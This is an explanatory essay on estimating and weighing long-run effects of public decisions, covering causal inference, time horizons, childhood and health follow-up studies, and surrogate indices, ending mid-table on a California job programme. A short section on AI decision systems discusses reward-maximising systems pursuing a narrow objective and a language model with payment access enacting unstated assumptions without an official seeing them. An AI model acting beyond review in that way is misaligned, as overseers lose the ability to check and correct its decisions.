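# Weighing the consequences of decisions decades ahead, and what this requires of AI decision systems

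## What weighing a distant consequence involves

Governments, health services and school systems regularly make decisions whose main effects come decades later. A sea wall, a limit on salt in bread and an extra year of schooling all have early costs, while much of the benefit goes to people who are alive today but will be much older when they receive it. Economists and statisticians have methods for estimating such effects and weighing them against costs, and political scientists study whether institutions act on the results. AI researchers also study the problem, because public bodies now use software to rank applicants and forecast risks, and some software can carry out decisions as well as inform them.

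In a hypothetical programme, a council pays £1,000 per child today for extra teaching at age five. In year 30, when the children are 35, the teaching yields an average benefit of £3,000 per child after adjusting for inflation, though some children gain a lot and others perhaps nothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that the whole benefit arrives in that year.

### The steps, and how each can fail

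The £3,000 is a forecast of a future benefit. Somebody has to predict what will be different about these people at 35 because of the teaching, and then value that difference by deciding what better health or higher pay is worth. To compare that value with £1,000 spent now, economists discount future benefits, giving them less weight the later they come. The council then decides, and corrects the decision later if the evidence turns out differently.

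Official practice follows roughly this order. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its manual for judging spending proposals in advance, describes a cycle of rationale, objectives, appraisal, monitoring, evaluation and feedback. Predicting, valuing and comparing all belong to appraisal, and the last three stages exist so that officials can learn and change course. The companion manual on evaluation, the *Magenta Book* (2026), acknowledges that real proposals rarely go through the cycle in strict order.

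A mistake at any one step, such as prediction, can undo good work at all the others. The 35-year-olds who had the teaching may be £3,000 better off than their classmates, but if keen parents signed them up and £2,400 of the gap would have appeared anyway, the council has paid £1,000 for £600 of benefit.

The forecast can also be right while the valuation is too narrow. If the £3,000 consists of £900 in higher pay and £2,100 in better health, an official who counts only pay will see a loss and reject the programme. An official who counts everything, but only for the first ten years, will see a cost and no benefit. Even if the analysis is sound, the council may spend the money on potholes instead, because the councillors who approve the teaching will probably have left office long before any of the children turns 35.

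Correction is meant to fix errors in the other steps, but it mostly can't when the result takes thirty years to arrive. If the council enrols a new class every year, about thirty more classes will have started, at £1,000 a child, before the first class reaches 35 and shows whether the forecast was right. Delaying the second class until then wouldn't solve the problem, because if the teaching works, thirty years of children would go without it. So the council has to rely on whatever it can measure earlier and on evidence from similar programmes that began long ago.

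(Errors can also cancel. An inflated forecast and a stingy valuation might land on the right answer, but nobody should plan on it.)

### Finding out what a decision changed

A long-run effect is the difference between an outcome measured ten or more years after a decision and what that outcome would have been without the decision. Most of the difficulty comes from the counterfactual, which is what would have happened otherwise, because nobody can observe it for the people who got a programme.

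Statisticians write this with two potential outcomes for each person. Let Y(1) be a child's situation at 35 with the extra teaching and Y(0) the same child's situation at 35 without it. The effect on that child is Y(1) − Y(0). Any actual child either had the teaching or didn't, so one of the two numbers is always missing, a difficulty that Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, introduce under its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers therefore usually aim for an average over many people:

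average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where E stands for the average across the population. In the invented programme this average is £3,000. In the version with the keen parents, the gap between the two groups is still £3,000 but the average effect is only £600.

The British government's *Green Book* makes the same distinction in its own terms. The counterfactual is "business as usual", outcomes that would have happened anyway are "deadweight", and only the remainder, "additionality", counts as the proposal's effect. Business as usual can include other action on the same problem. Without the council's programme, some parents would hire a tutor and some schools would pay for the hours from their existing budgets, and a fair appraisal has to allow for both. For an effect thirty years off, the appraiser has to forecast thirty years of business as usual, which is not obviously easier than forecasting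 what would happen with the proposal.

The cleanest way to estimate what would have happened without the programme is a randomised trial. The council has 2,000 applicants and 1,000 places, and it draws lots. Because chance alone separates the two groups, they should be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to record, such as how keen the parents are. Any later difference larger than chance would produce is then the programme's effect. However, a trial often requires staff to deliver the programme more strictly than they normally would, and the *Magenta Book* warns that this can make the result a poorer guide to what happens elsewhere. A trial that begins today also won't produce results for participants at age 35 until the 2050s.

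In a natural experiment, something outside the researchers' control divides people into those who got a programme and those who did not, or who got less of it. Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*. Their example is the minimum price that Scotland set for alcohol in 2018. England had no such policy, so researchers could compare changes in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in the two countries before and after. Natural experiments also let researchers study long-run effects without waiting decades for them. If a council ran out of money in 1996 after funding half its districts, researchers can now compare 35-year-olds from the funded and unfunded districts, though the districts may have differed to begin with. Some researchers reserve the term for cases in which the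 division was as good as random. Craig and colleagues prefer the broad definition, arguing that "as good as random" is hard to define and that a study's label is a poor guide to its quality.

Studies measure different outcomes, such as reading and blood pressure, so researchers need a common unit for reporting what they find. They often use the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely results spread around their average. On a bell-shaped scale, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the middle. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the SD. On a reading test with an SD of 15 points, a gain of 3 points is an effect of 0.2 SD, enough to move a child from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. The same gain would be 0.3 SD among children whose scores had an SD of only 10 points, so the effect size depends on the spread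 of scores as well as the gain. Expressing an effect in pounds requires a separate judgement of what it is worth.

Small effects also require large studies. Under the usual conventions (a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one), a simple trial needs about 390 children in each group to detect an effect of 0.2 SD and about 1,570 to detect one of 0.1 SD. Researchers must still be in touch with that many when they measure the outcome, and after thirty years they will have lost touch with many of the participants.

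Few decisions can wait decades for an outcome, so people use a proxy, something they can measure soon that stands in for an outcome that is late or hard to measure. A reading score at age eight is a proxy for pay at 35. Economists sometimes combine several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome, called a surrogate index. Other proxies stand in for things that are hard to measure at any date. Liu and colleagues describe software that picks out patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs, which it uses as a proxy for how ill they are. They point out that this choice follows from what hospitals record. Hospitals keep billing data because they need to send bills. The proxy fails for a patient who is seriously ill but seldom gets treatment, because that patient's costs are low and so the patient looks healthy.

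### How far ahead to count

The horizon of a decision is how far into the future its consequences are counted. (AI researchers also use "time horizon" for the length of task that a system can complete.) The UK government tells its officials to count consequences over 60 years for infrastructure such as roads and new buildings, 30 for refurbishing existing ones, and 10 for regulations and, by default, everything else. Applied literally, the 10-year horizon would include the £1,000 for extra teaching but not the £3,000. Under the same guidance, however, the horizon should cover a proposal's whole lifetime, and departments can agree a special period with the Treasury for cases such as vaccination and nuclear waste, whose effects can last more than 60 years.

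Schooling, diet and flood defences have most of their effects roughly ten to sixty years after a decision. After sixty years, a child who was five is 65. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) make the much larger claim that the most important feature of what people do today is its impact on the far future, which they take to begin about 100 years after the decision. A programme that benefits a five-year-old at age 35 can be justified without that claim, because the people who benefit are already alive and somebody can eventually check whether it worked.

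### Three kinds of AI decision system

The phrase "AI decision system" covers at least three arrangements, which divide the steps of weighing a consequence differently between software and people.

The most familiar is a model that predicts an outcome for an official. It takes what the council knows about a child and returns, say, the probability that the child will leave school without qualifications. The official is then supposed to decide what to do. But predicting an outcome is a different task from predicting what a decision will change. Suppose one place remains and there are two children. The first will very likely leave school early with or without the extra teaching, which would be worth £500 to her at 35. The second is at middling risk, and the teaching would be worth £5,000 to him. In the notation above, a risk score ranks children by their expected Y(0) and gives the place to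 the first child, while a score built on effects ranks them by their expected Y(1) − Y(0) and gives it to the second.

Neither rule is simply a mistake. Liu and colleagues allow that helping the neediest first can be a good aim, and ask only that institutions choose it openly, knowing how much total benefit it gives up. They worry more about training a model on past outcomes without accounting for who received help, a third practice that they find to be the common one. If high-risk children in the old records did well because they had tutors, the model will learn to rate such children as low-risk, and will keep doing so after the tutors have gone.

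So even a system that only predicts should aim for predictions that lead to good decisions, which is not quite the same as aiming for accuracy. *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (2025) derives the conditions under which a predictive model leads to the best decisions in a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. These conditions differ from the usual aim of fitting the data as closely as possible. An error does no harm if it never affects the choice, but even a small one can lead to a much worse decision if it falls near the point where the choice flips.

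The second arrangement removes the official from the individual choice. In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts it to increase its expected total reward. Such a system might decide each term which children get extra teaching and for how many hours, with the rise in their reading scores as its reward. An optimiser is a system that searches for the action or policy that scores highest on a stated objective, which is the quantity the system is built or trained to maximise. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, caution that a thing can be the product of optimisation without doing any. A bottle cap keeps water in very well, but its designer did the searching. Similarly, a training algorithm is an optimiser, but the network it produces may or may not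 be one, depending on how it works internally.

"Objective" has a looser meaning in government, where it is a statement of the outcomes a proposal should bring about. The UK government also tells officials not to choose by the benefit-cost ratio alone, but to weigh risks, who gains and loses, and effects that can't be valued in pounds. A reward-maximising system doesn't take these other considerations into account unless somebody builds them in. Whoever wrote the reward has decided how much each outcome counts, and usually how far ahead to count outcomes, before the first child enrols. If the reward is reading scores, the system's choices will favour health at 35 only so far as it goes along with reading.

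The third is a language model that advises or acts. Its developers train it on text and then on ratings or scores of its answers, and an official can ask it in plain English whether the council should fund the teaching. The answer may combine predictions, valuations, comparisons and a recommendation on a single page. This is convenient, but a reader may find it hard to tell which counterfactual the model assumed, or whether it left out consequences after ten years. Usually nobody has set a time horizon for the model the way the Treasury sets one for a road, so how far ahead the answer extends depends on the wording of the question and on the model's training.

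These categories describe functions, and one system can perform several of them. Liu and colleagues intend their analysis of prediction to apply to generative AI as much as to older statistical models, and a language model can produce a risk score. If the same model has access to the council's email and payment systems, it can also enrol the children and pay the teachers. If it does, an unstated assumption in its reasoning takes effect without an official having seen it.

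## What childhood and health studies show decades later

The council example assumed a benefit of £3,000 at age 35. Researchers have looked for real effects of this kind by following up children from randomised trials, sometimes decades later, and by studying past natural experiments. On average they find a small benefit in adulthood, but early results have been poor predictors of which programmes produce it.

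### Twenty-nine programmes, from childhood to adulthood

*Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest collection of trials. It is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many separate studies. It includes American trials that randomly assigned children to a programme meant to improve their thinking or social skills, that ended before high school, and that measured the participants both at the end of the programme and after they turned 18. A search of 7,201 abstracts yielded 25 studies. Four of these compared two programmes with the same control group, so the analysis covers 29 programmes, with 179 effects measured at the end of the programmes and 497 in adulthood.

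The programmes include nurse visits to new mothers, preschools, smaller primary classes, a classroom game that rewards good behaviour, lotteries for charter schools, and drug-prevention courses for young teenagers. The average programme ran around 1991, lasted about two years and began when the children were about seven. The adult measurements came 14 years later on average, and 49 years later at the longest.

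Hart and colleagues averaged the effects in two ways, and the choice makes a surprising difference. All figures are in SDs.

| Averaging method | Programme end | 6–12 months later | 1–2 years later | Adulthood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reported effect counts separately | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Each programme counts once | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

With the first method, a study that reports dozens of adult outcomes can have more influence than one that reports three. The second method suits a council better because a council chooses between programmes, not outcomes. For the 0.04 SD figure, Hart and colleagues give a 95% prediction interval of 0.00 to 0.09, which is the expected range for the true effect of another similar programme. A new programme might therefore have anywhere from no effect on adults to about twice the average effect.

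An effect of 0.04 SD would move someone from the middle of the population to a little above the 51st percentile. In this sample, an effect of 0.05 SD corresponded to a rise of about three percentage points in college enrolment, so 0.04 SD would correspond to between two and three points. A cheap programme that reaches a great many children could still be worth running with an effect that small.

Fadeout is the shrinking of a programme's measured effect after the programme ends. It is clearest in the 13 programmes where researchers gave the same test more than once. About half of the initial effect remained after six to twelve months, and about a quarter after one to two years. In *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development*, the effects then seem to level off. This pattern doesn't fit the well-known theory that skills beget skills, under which an early gain should last or even grow.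 It also doesn't fit the idea of a "sleeper effect", in which the benefit vanishes during childhood and returns strongly later, because the adult effects are about as large as what remained after fadeout.

Both groups of children go on learning after a preschool programme ends, and fadeout usually happens because those who missed the programme catch up, not because those who attended forget what they learned. Once the control group has caught up, the treated children know no more than they would have known without the programme. For this reason, the same research team disagrees, in Education Next's *Why Do Most Education Interventions Fade Out Over Time?*, with educators who see the catch-up as good news. Benefits spilling over to classmates probably don't explain fadeout. In trials that had raised children's IQ, John Protzko found that the treated children's scores fell afterwards, while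 the control children's scores did not rise.

It is still unclear why an adult effect can outlast the skills that were supposed to cause it. Many researchers suspect that the programmes also changed something the tests missed, such as self-control or behaviour. That may be true of some programmes, but in an earlier collection of 86 trials the same team found that social and emotional gains faded about as quickly as cognitive ones. Another possibility is that a brief gain gives a child access to a later opportunity. A charter middle school might raise a girl's marks just long enough to get her into a good high school, after which it no longer matters whether the original gain lasts.

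Hart and colleagues favour their own theory, in which a gain in one skill slightly improves many others. A child who learns letter sounds early may enjoy reading more and get on better with her teacher. Each of these changes is hard to detect, but together they might make a small, lasting difference. A simulation based on the theory roughly reproduced the pattern in the trials. However, the study was not designed to test the theory, which is hard to refute because it allows everything to affect everything else a little.

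### Early gains as a forecast

Most childhood programmes rest on the assumption that a larger gain in childhood leads to a larger gain in adulthood. Hart and colleagues checked this by giving each programme one average effect at its end and one in adulthood, and fitting a line through the 29 pairs:

adult effect ≈ 0.03 + 0.13 × effect at programme end.

The line predicts an adult effect of about 0.04 SD for a programme that raises children's skills by 0.1 SD and about 0.07 SD for one that raises them by 0.3 SD, so tripling the early gain adds very little to the adult effect. The constant, 0.03 SD, makes up about three quarters of the average adult effect and does not depend on the measured gains in childhood.

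Even this weak relationship is uncertain. If there were no relationship, chance would produce a slope at least this far from zero about 30% of the time. The slope also depends heavily on single programmes. It drops to 0.04 without the Perry Preschool Project, a trial from the 1960s, and rises to 0.21 without Higher Achievement, an after-school and summer programme for able pupils.

Effects measured a little later, one to two years after a programme ended, were better predictors of adult effects. Their slope with adult effects was 0.94, close to one for one. That would make sense if adult effects depend on the part of the gain that survives the first couple of years. But only 13 programmes had such measurements, and among the eight that had used the same tests throughout, the slope was 0.71, with a wide margin of error. The finding is promising for anyone who has to predict adult outcomes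 early, but it is still tentative.

The average of 0.04 SD also warrants caution because the December 2025 version of the study had not been peer reviewed, and Hart and colleagues had not registered their analysis plan in advance. Registration matters here because they had many reasonable choices to make, some of which change the answer. For example, when they left out the effects that had taken the most arithmetic to reconstruct, the slope rose from 0.13 to 0.61, or to 0.37 when they also left out Perry.

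Less precise studies, which are mostly the smaller ones, also reported larger adult effects. This often happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, although the small trials may instead have run more intensive programmes. One standard correction cuts the averages by 40 to 90%, but it is known to overcorrect. Two versions of another method give opposite results. In one, the adult effects appear 40 to 50% too low, and in the other they appear about 50% too high. The average effect is probably positive and small, and too uncertain to state to two decimal places.

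### Perry and Abecedarian

Much of the optimism about early childhood programmes comes from two small trials. Liao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) summarise both in *Home environment conditions during childhood and psychosocial outcomes across three generations*. The Perry Preschool Project enrolled 123 disadvantaged American children aged three and four. For two years the treated children had 12 hours of sessions a week, and staff visited their homes. The Abecedarian Project offered a similar programme to 111 children from birth to age five.

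Researchers claim large benefits for these projects. As adults, the Perry children who had the programme earned more, were more often in work and committed fewer crimes. Researchers have since reported that the children of participants in both projects were also more likely to finish college, have a job and be in good health.

By the conventions described earlier, a trial of 123 children can reliably detect only effects of about 0.5 SD or more, over ten times the average adult effect across the 29 programmes. A statistically significant estimate from a trial that small has to be large, and is quite likely an exaggeration. Perry's programme was far more intensive than most and had the largest average effects in the whole meta-analysis, both at programme end and in adulthood, so the likely exaggeration doesn't mean that it failed. But a council should not expect the same effects from a few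 extra hours of teaching.

The evidence for Perry's best-known result is weaker than its reputation suggests. Advocates have credited much of the programme's public return to lower crime among the men. According to Hart and colleagues, a 2008 reanalysis by Michael Anderson found only weak support for that effect and little sign of it in other early childhood trials. Anderson also noted that analyses of Perry had used between 60 and 120 participants and had examined different sets of outcomes.

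Perry's gain in IQ had faded to about zero by third grade, at around age eight, but gains on achievement tests, which measure what pupils have learned at school, remained noticeable throughout childhood and adolescence. Perry is also the standard example of an effect that disappears and then comes back, but Education Next calls this an oversimplification. IQ and crime alone show that pattern, while the full set of outcomes looks more like a benefit that shrank and then lasted.

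The Infant Health and Development Program, a later trial modelled on both projects, included 985 children. According to Liao and colleagues, it had protective effects up to age 18, which is some evidence that the earlier results weren't due to chance in small samples.

### Boston and Tennessee

Studies of large public programmes have much bigger samples, but their results contradict each other. The 25 studies in the meta-analysis do not cover either of the two most discussed programmes, in Boston and Tennessee.

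More families in Boston wanted public preschool places than the city had, so it assigned them by lottery. Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters (2023), in *The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston*, used these lotteries as a randomised trial. Children who attended preschool were later more likely to finish high school, take the SAT (a college entrance test) and go to college. They also got into less trouble in high school and were less likely to spend time in juvenile detention. Preschool had no detectable effect on their state achievement test scores, so an official who looked only at those scores could reasonably have concluded that the programme had no effect.

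The lottery doesn't show why college attendance rose. Pathak told MIT News that many things influence whether someone goes to college and that the behavioural results are relevant to it. A link is plausible, since a pupil who is never suspended has a better chance of graduating, but the lottery did not test it.

In Tennessee the state's pre-kindergarten programme for four-year-olds from low-income families also had more applicants than places. Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of a state prekindergarten program on children's achievement and behavior*, report what happened to 2,990 applicants, some of whom received an offer at random while the others went on a waiting list. Durkin and colleagues found that the children with an offer had lower test scores than the others in every year from third to sixth grade, and the gap was widest in sixth grade. They also broke school rules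 more often, had worse attendance and received special education services more often. They were no more or less likely to repeat a year. (The researchers later corrected two supplementary tables, in which they had coded the treatment variable backwards.)

Sixth graders are about 12, so these results come about seven years after the programme, short of the ten years that define a long-run effect here. The Boston preschool group also had poor test scores in childhood, but had better outcomes at 18. However, its behaviour had improved, while the Tennessee group's got worse. If better behaviour led the Boston children to college, a similar later gain is less likely in Tennessee.

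About a third of the Tennessee children who missed out on the state preschool programme went to private preschools or to Head Start, the federal preschool programme for poor families, according to Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers*. The trial therefore shows that the state programme did worse than the mixture of arrangements these families would otherwise have made, not that it did worse than staying at home. That comparison suits a family in Tennessee at the time, but it may be wrong for a council where no other preschool is available.

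### Changes in teaching, home and income

Bierman, Heinrichs and colleagues (2025), in *How a Preschool Intervention Affected High School Outcomes*, followed 356 children from Head Start preschool classrooms to the end of high school, 14 years after they began. The researchers randomly assigned some classrooms to receive a reading programme and extra lessons on understanding emotions and getting along with others. In high school, teachers reported fewer emotional symptoms among children from those classrooms (0.41 SD), and combined ratings by teachers, parents and pupils showed fewer behaviour problems (0.27 SD). The programme had no direct effect on marks or on graduating on time.

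The early gains in vocabulary and knowledge of print faded soon after the children started school, while the social gains lasted through primary school. This doesn't fit well with the finding that both kinds of gain fade at the same rate. One trial with 356 children can't outweigh an average across 86 trials, but it suggests that there are some real exceptions to that average.

Liao and colleagues studied a much larger change in children's lives, adoption into another family. They used Swedish registers to find siblings born between 1950 and 1980, one of whom had been adopted before age ten while the other stayed. At least one of their parents had a psychiatric diagnosis, a suicide attempt or a criminal record. The main sample had 4,254 full siblings. By the end of 2020, 29.8% of the adopted siblings had received a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 36.1% of those who stayed. Criminal convictions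 were also less common among the adopted siblings (26.1% compared with 34.0%), and university attendance was more common (26.0% compared with 15.2%).

The sibling who left was not chosen at random, so the two may have differed from the start, and comparing siblings removes only the differences between families. The figures still give a sense of scale. Moving to an entirely new home for the rest of childhood was associated with a difference of 11 percentage points in university attendance. A quarter of that would be a very good result for a programme that takes up a few hours a week for a year or two.

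Giving families money is a smaller and more practical change than adoption. In the Baby's First Years trial, researchers recruited 1,000 American mothers with incomes below the poverty line shortly after they gave birth in 2018 and 2019, and gave them either $333 or $20 a month. *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development* (Noble, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the children at age four. The researchers found no difference between the two groups in language, executive function (the ability to plan and control one's attention), social and emotional development, brain activity or any of three secondary outcomes (The Washington Times, 2025).

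In September 2026 the trial produced a more hopeful result. The higher payments caused a small difference in a chemical marker on the children's DNA that researchers use to estimate biological ageing, according to *Cash transfers to mothers with low income may slow biological aging*, a notice from Duke University's population research institute. People with the more favourable marker tend to be healthier as adults. But the marker is a proxy, and the children are about eight, so nobody can know until they are much older whether changing it in early childhood changes their health at 50. After so many null results, it would also be wise to wait for another trial to find the same difference.

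### Sugar rationing and disease in middle age

Sugar rationing in Britain let researchers study the link between diet in infancy and disease some fifty years later. The government rationed sugar from July 1942 until September 1953. According to *Exposure to sugar rationing in first 1000 days after conception* (BMJ, 2025), adults got about 8 ounces of sugar a week and 12 ounces of sweets a month, and children under two got none of either. Average adult sugar consumption was 41 grams a day in early 1953 and rose to about 80 soon after rationing ended.

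Babies conceived in 1951 therefore spent their first thousand days, from conception to about their second birthday, in a country with little sugar, while babies conceived in 1954 did not. Since no parent could have timed a pregnancy around a date that hadn't been announced, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Gracner and colleagues used this break to compare adults in UK Biobank, a research project that recruited more than 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010, when both groups were in their fifties.

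Rationing in early life reduced the risk of type 2 diabetes by 35% and of high blood pressure by 20%, and delayed their onset by four and two years respectively, according to the trade publication Nutrition Insight. These are relative reductions. If 10 in every 100 people without rationing developed diabetes, a 35% reduction would mean that 6.5 in every 100 people with rationing did.

Comparing people by how long they experienced rationing provides a further check. Someone born in early 1954 experienced it only in the womb, while someone born in late 1951 experienced it until about age two. If sugar in early life does the damage, longer rationing should protect people more. Consistent with this, rationing only before birth reduced the risk, and rationing that continued after birth reduced it further.

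Nobody recorded what each mother or baby ate, so researchers infer each person's exposure from their date of birth, as *Sugar restriction in the first 1000 days after conception* acknowledges. Anything else that changed for babies between 1951 and 1956 could also contribute to the difference. The most obvious candidate is the rationing of other foods, which ended soon after sugar rationing. The sample also includes only people who were alive and willing to take part in their fifties. One could also have predicted the opposite result. *Prenatal sugar exposure shapes late-life human capital and health* points out that more sugar might have helped to prevent undernutrition before birth, which is also associated with later disease.

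Many later papers have used the same end of rationing to study heart disease, lung disease and, in the preprint *Early-Life Sugar Restriction and Long-Term Risk of Cancer*, cancer among 64,761 people. *Early-Life Sugar Restrictions Reduce Genetic Disparities in Adult Adiposity*, from March 2026, finds that rationing up to age two narrowed the gap in obesity between people at high and low genetic risk by 40%. All of these studies take their participants from UK Biobank and compare roughly the same birth years, so they are not independent replications. If something other than sugar changed in 1953 or 1954, it will have affected all of them.

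The August 2026 paper *Dietary sugar exposure in early life and risk of adult mental health* uses two comparison groups, one born soon after sugar rationing ended and the other in 1956, after all food rationing had ended. This may help separate the effect of sugar from that of the rest of the diet. An independent test would need another country, or another data set, where sugar became plentiful at a different time. Until someone finds one, the diabetes result is the best evidence in this area that diet in infancy can affect health half a century later, but it depends on a single historical event.

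### Feeding and sanitation in Zimbabwe

A trial in rural Zimbabwe tested early nutrition more strictly, but over a shorter period. Between 2012 and 2015, researchers enrolled pregnant women and randomly assigned 212 areas to four groups. In one group, health workers encouraged good infant feeding and provided a daily nutritional supplement for infants aged 6 to 18 months. In another, families received a latrine, handwashing stations, soap, chlorine for drinking water and a clean play space. The third group received both programmes, and the fourth received only standard care.

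At 18 months the feeding programme seemed to have worked. It reduced stunting (being far too short for one's age) by 21% among children whose mothers did not have HIV. The sanitation programme made no difference to growth, and neither programme improved children's development at age two.

Piper, Mazhanga and colleagues (2024) followed up the children at age seven in *School-age growth and development following infant feeding and/or water, sanitation, and hygiene*. The 1,002 children they tested, out of 3,676 measured at 18 months, all came from one of the two original districts. Neither programme affected the main outcome, a score from eight tests of thinking and memory. Children from the feeding groups had slightly stronger grips, by 0.28 kg, and those from the sanitation groups had slightly fewer emotional and behavioural difficulties. With two programmes and more than ten outcomes, one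 or two such differences would not be surprising even if neither programme had any effect.

The height advantage seen at 18 months had also disappeared by age seven, so this proxy was a poor guide to later results. The trial had an 86% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD on thinking, but it could easily have missed one of 0.04 SD. The sanitation comparison had also weakened, because the researchers rightly built latrines for all the other families after the 18-month visit. The results at age seven therefore compare children who had a latrine from the start with children who got one about a year and a half later.

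Results from seven-year-olds in Zimbabwe can't settle what will happen in adulthood. Piper and colleagues cite a 1970s trial in Guatemala in which a protein supplement had small effects on growth in the first two years, but the children later did better at school and earned more as adults. Researchers can't tell yet whether Zimbabwe differs from Guatemala or whether it is too early to see similar effects.

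### Why there is so little evidence

The main obstacle is sample size. A simple trial needs about 9,800 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.04 SD on a single outcome. The largest trial in the meta-analysis had 10,170 children in total, and the average one had 916. If a trial of average size loses a fifth of its participants by adulthood, it can reliably detect only effects of about 0.21 SD or larger. Most of the trials were therefore too small to reliably detect the effect that the meta-analysis reports. Pooling them helps, but it is hard to work out what makes some programmes succeed when there are only 29 to compare.

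Keeping in touch with participants is expensive. The children in Bierman and colleagues' trial started in 44 Head Start classrooms, and a year later they were spread across 202 kindergarten classrooms in 82 schools. Losing participants (known as attrition) shrinks the sample and can also bias the results. If the families who benefited most from a programme move away for better jobs, the results for those who remain will understate its effect. Public records avoid much of this problem. The Tennessee researchers could follow pupils through the state's school data without having to find anyone, and Hart and colleagues recommend doing the same for old trials that nobody has yet followed into adulthood. However, a school database contains test scores and suspensions but very little about health or happiness.

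Researchers and funders may also prefer to follow up programmes that began well, which would make early programmes look better than they are. Hart and colleagues looked for this and did not find it. The programmes in their sample had an average effect of 0.15 SD when they ended, slightly less than the 0.20 SD in their larger collection of trials, most of which had no adult follow-up. They found more sign of selection within trials, where the outcomes that researchers chose to measure again had started with larger effects, 0.20 SD on average, than the full set of outcomes.

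Money and patience could fix some of these problems, but the world will still change while the children grow up. When Perry began, its control children mostly stayed at home. Bierman and colleagues note that 45 of the 50 American states now fund preschool and most four-year-olds attend. A new programme therefore has to do better than another preschool, and trials that make this comparison often show smaller benefits. Liao and colleagues mention a meta-analysis in which the effects of American early childhood programmes shrank over the decades, presumably because the safety net for children outside them had improved. If so, Perry's results could be correct for the 1960s and still poorly predict how a child who enrols this year will fare.

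The programmes also change. Partly in response to the first results from Tennessee, the state passed a law in 2016 to improve its pre-kindergarten classes, which must now use research-based curricula. By the time the children in the trial reach 35, Tennessee will have been running a different programme for decades. The council has the same difficulty with its extra teaching. Anyone who is 35 in 2026 was five in 1996, so the most recent evidence the council could have about outcomes at 35 comes from the classrooms of thirty years ago.

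## Predicting long-run effects from early measurements

A council that can't wait until its pupils are 35 to see how a programme affects their pay can test them at eight. It may also find people who are 35 now and whose primary schools recorded how they were doing at eight. Economists combine the two sources to build a surrogate index, because the pupils have no adult pay yet and the 35-year-olds never had the programme.

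### How the surrogate index works

Medical researchers have long relied on single early measures. In cancer trials, they often measure tumour size because waiting to see how long patients live takes years. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine many early measures into one prediction and work out when the result can be trusted.

The council starts with the old records and fits the late outcome to the early measurements. Suppose the records contain a reading score at age eight and a teacher's rating of behaviour from 0 to 10, and that among today's 35-year-olds the best-fitting line is

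predicted pay at 35 = £14,000 + £100 × reading score + £500 × behaviour rating.

Next, the council applies this line to every child in its new trial. The children who had the extra teaching average 103 on the reading test and 6.2 for behaviour, so their predicted pay is £27,400. The control children average 100 and 5, which gives £26,500. The difference of £900 is the estimated effect of the programme on pay at 35, available about 27 years before that pay could be measured.

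In general notation, Y is the late outcome, S is the set of early measurements and X is anything recorded before the programme began, such as the parents' education. The surrogate index is

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], fitted in the old data,

and the estimate is

effect = E[μ(S, X) | treated] − E[μ(S, X) | control], averaged over the new trial.

This version is for a randomised trial, which needs no adjustment for differences between the groups. When the index is linear, an analyst can get the same answer more quickly by multiplying the programme's effect on each early measure by that measure's coefficient and adding the results. In the example, this gives 3 × £100 + 1.2 × £500 = £900, as before.

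The index also weights each early measure by how well it predicts the outcome that people care about. Researchers with mixed early results often instead play down those that are not statistically significant and weigh the rest by intuition.

### What has to be true

The calculation would give £900 even if the real long-run effect were different. Randomisation makes the treated and control children comparable, but three further conditions must hold for the estimate to be correct.

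The early measures must capture the teaching's whole effect on later pay. Once someone knows a child's reading and behaviour at eight, learning whether she had the extra teaching should not change their prediction of her pay. Suppose the teaching also makes children more confident, and this adds £400 to their pay without showing up in either measure. The true effect is then £1,300, but the index still gives £900. Using several measures makes this condition easier to meet. If the council had only reading scores, the fitted line might give £130 per point, and the estimate would fall to £390.

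There must also be no hidden confounding, meaning no unrecorded cause that affects both the early measures and the late outcome. Children from homes full of books tend to read well at eight, and they may earn more at 35 for reasons that have little to do with reading, such as their parents' contacts. If only £40 of the £100 per point comes from reading itself, a gain of three points is worth £120 instead of £300. The index overestimates the benefit here, whereas it underestimated the benefit when confidence was left out. Statisticians usually call these two conditions together surrogacy.

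Finally, the relation between early measures and adult outcomes must be the same for the new children as it was for the earlier group. People who are 35 today were eight in about 1999, and employers may reward different things in the 2050s, when today's eight-year-olds reach that age. Athey and colleagues call this condition comparability, and point out that earlier researchers had relied on it without stating it. If it fails, the error in the prediction grows with the programme's effect on the early measures, because that effect is multiplied by the wrong coefficient.

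The council can't check surrogacy or comparability with the data it has, because neither data set records the programme, the early measures and pay at 35 for the same person. To find out whether an index works, researchers need a trial that has already measured the long-run outcome.

### A job programme in California

Athey and colleagues used a trial of Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a programme California introduced in the 1980s to help people on welfare find work. Evaluators randomly assigned people to the programme or to a control group. In Riverside County the trial covered 5,445 people. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the employment rate of those assigned to it by an average of 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2).

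The researchers then set aside the nine-year results for Riverside and tried to predict them. Their old data came from 13,725 people at the programme's sites in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in which group. They fitted a model to predict employment over nine years from employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters, and applied it to Riverside. For comparison, they also made a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will last.

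| Quarters of data used | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
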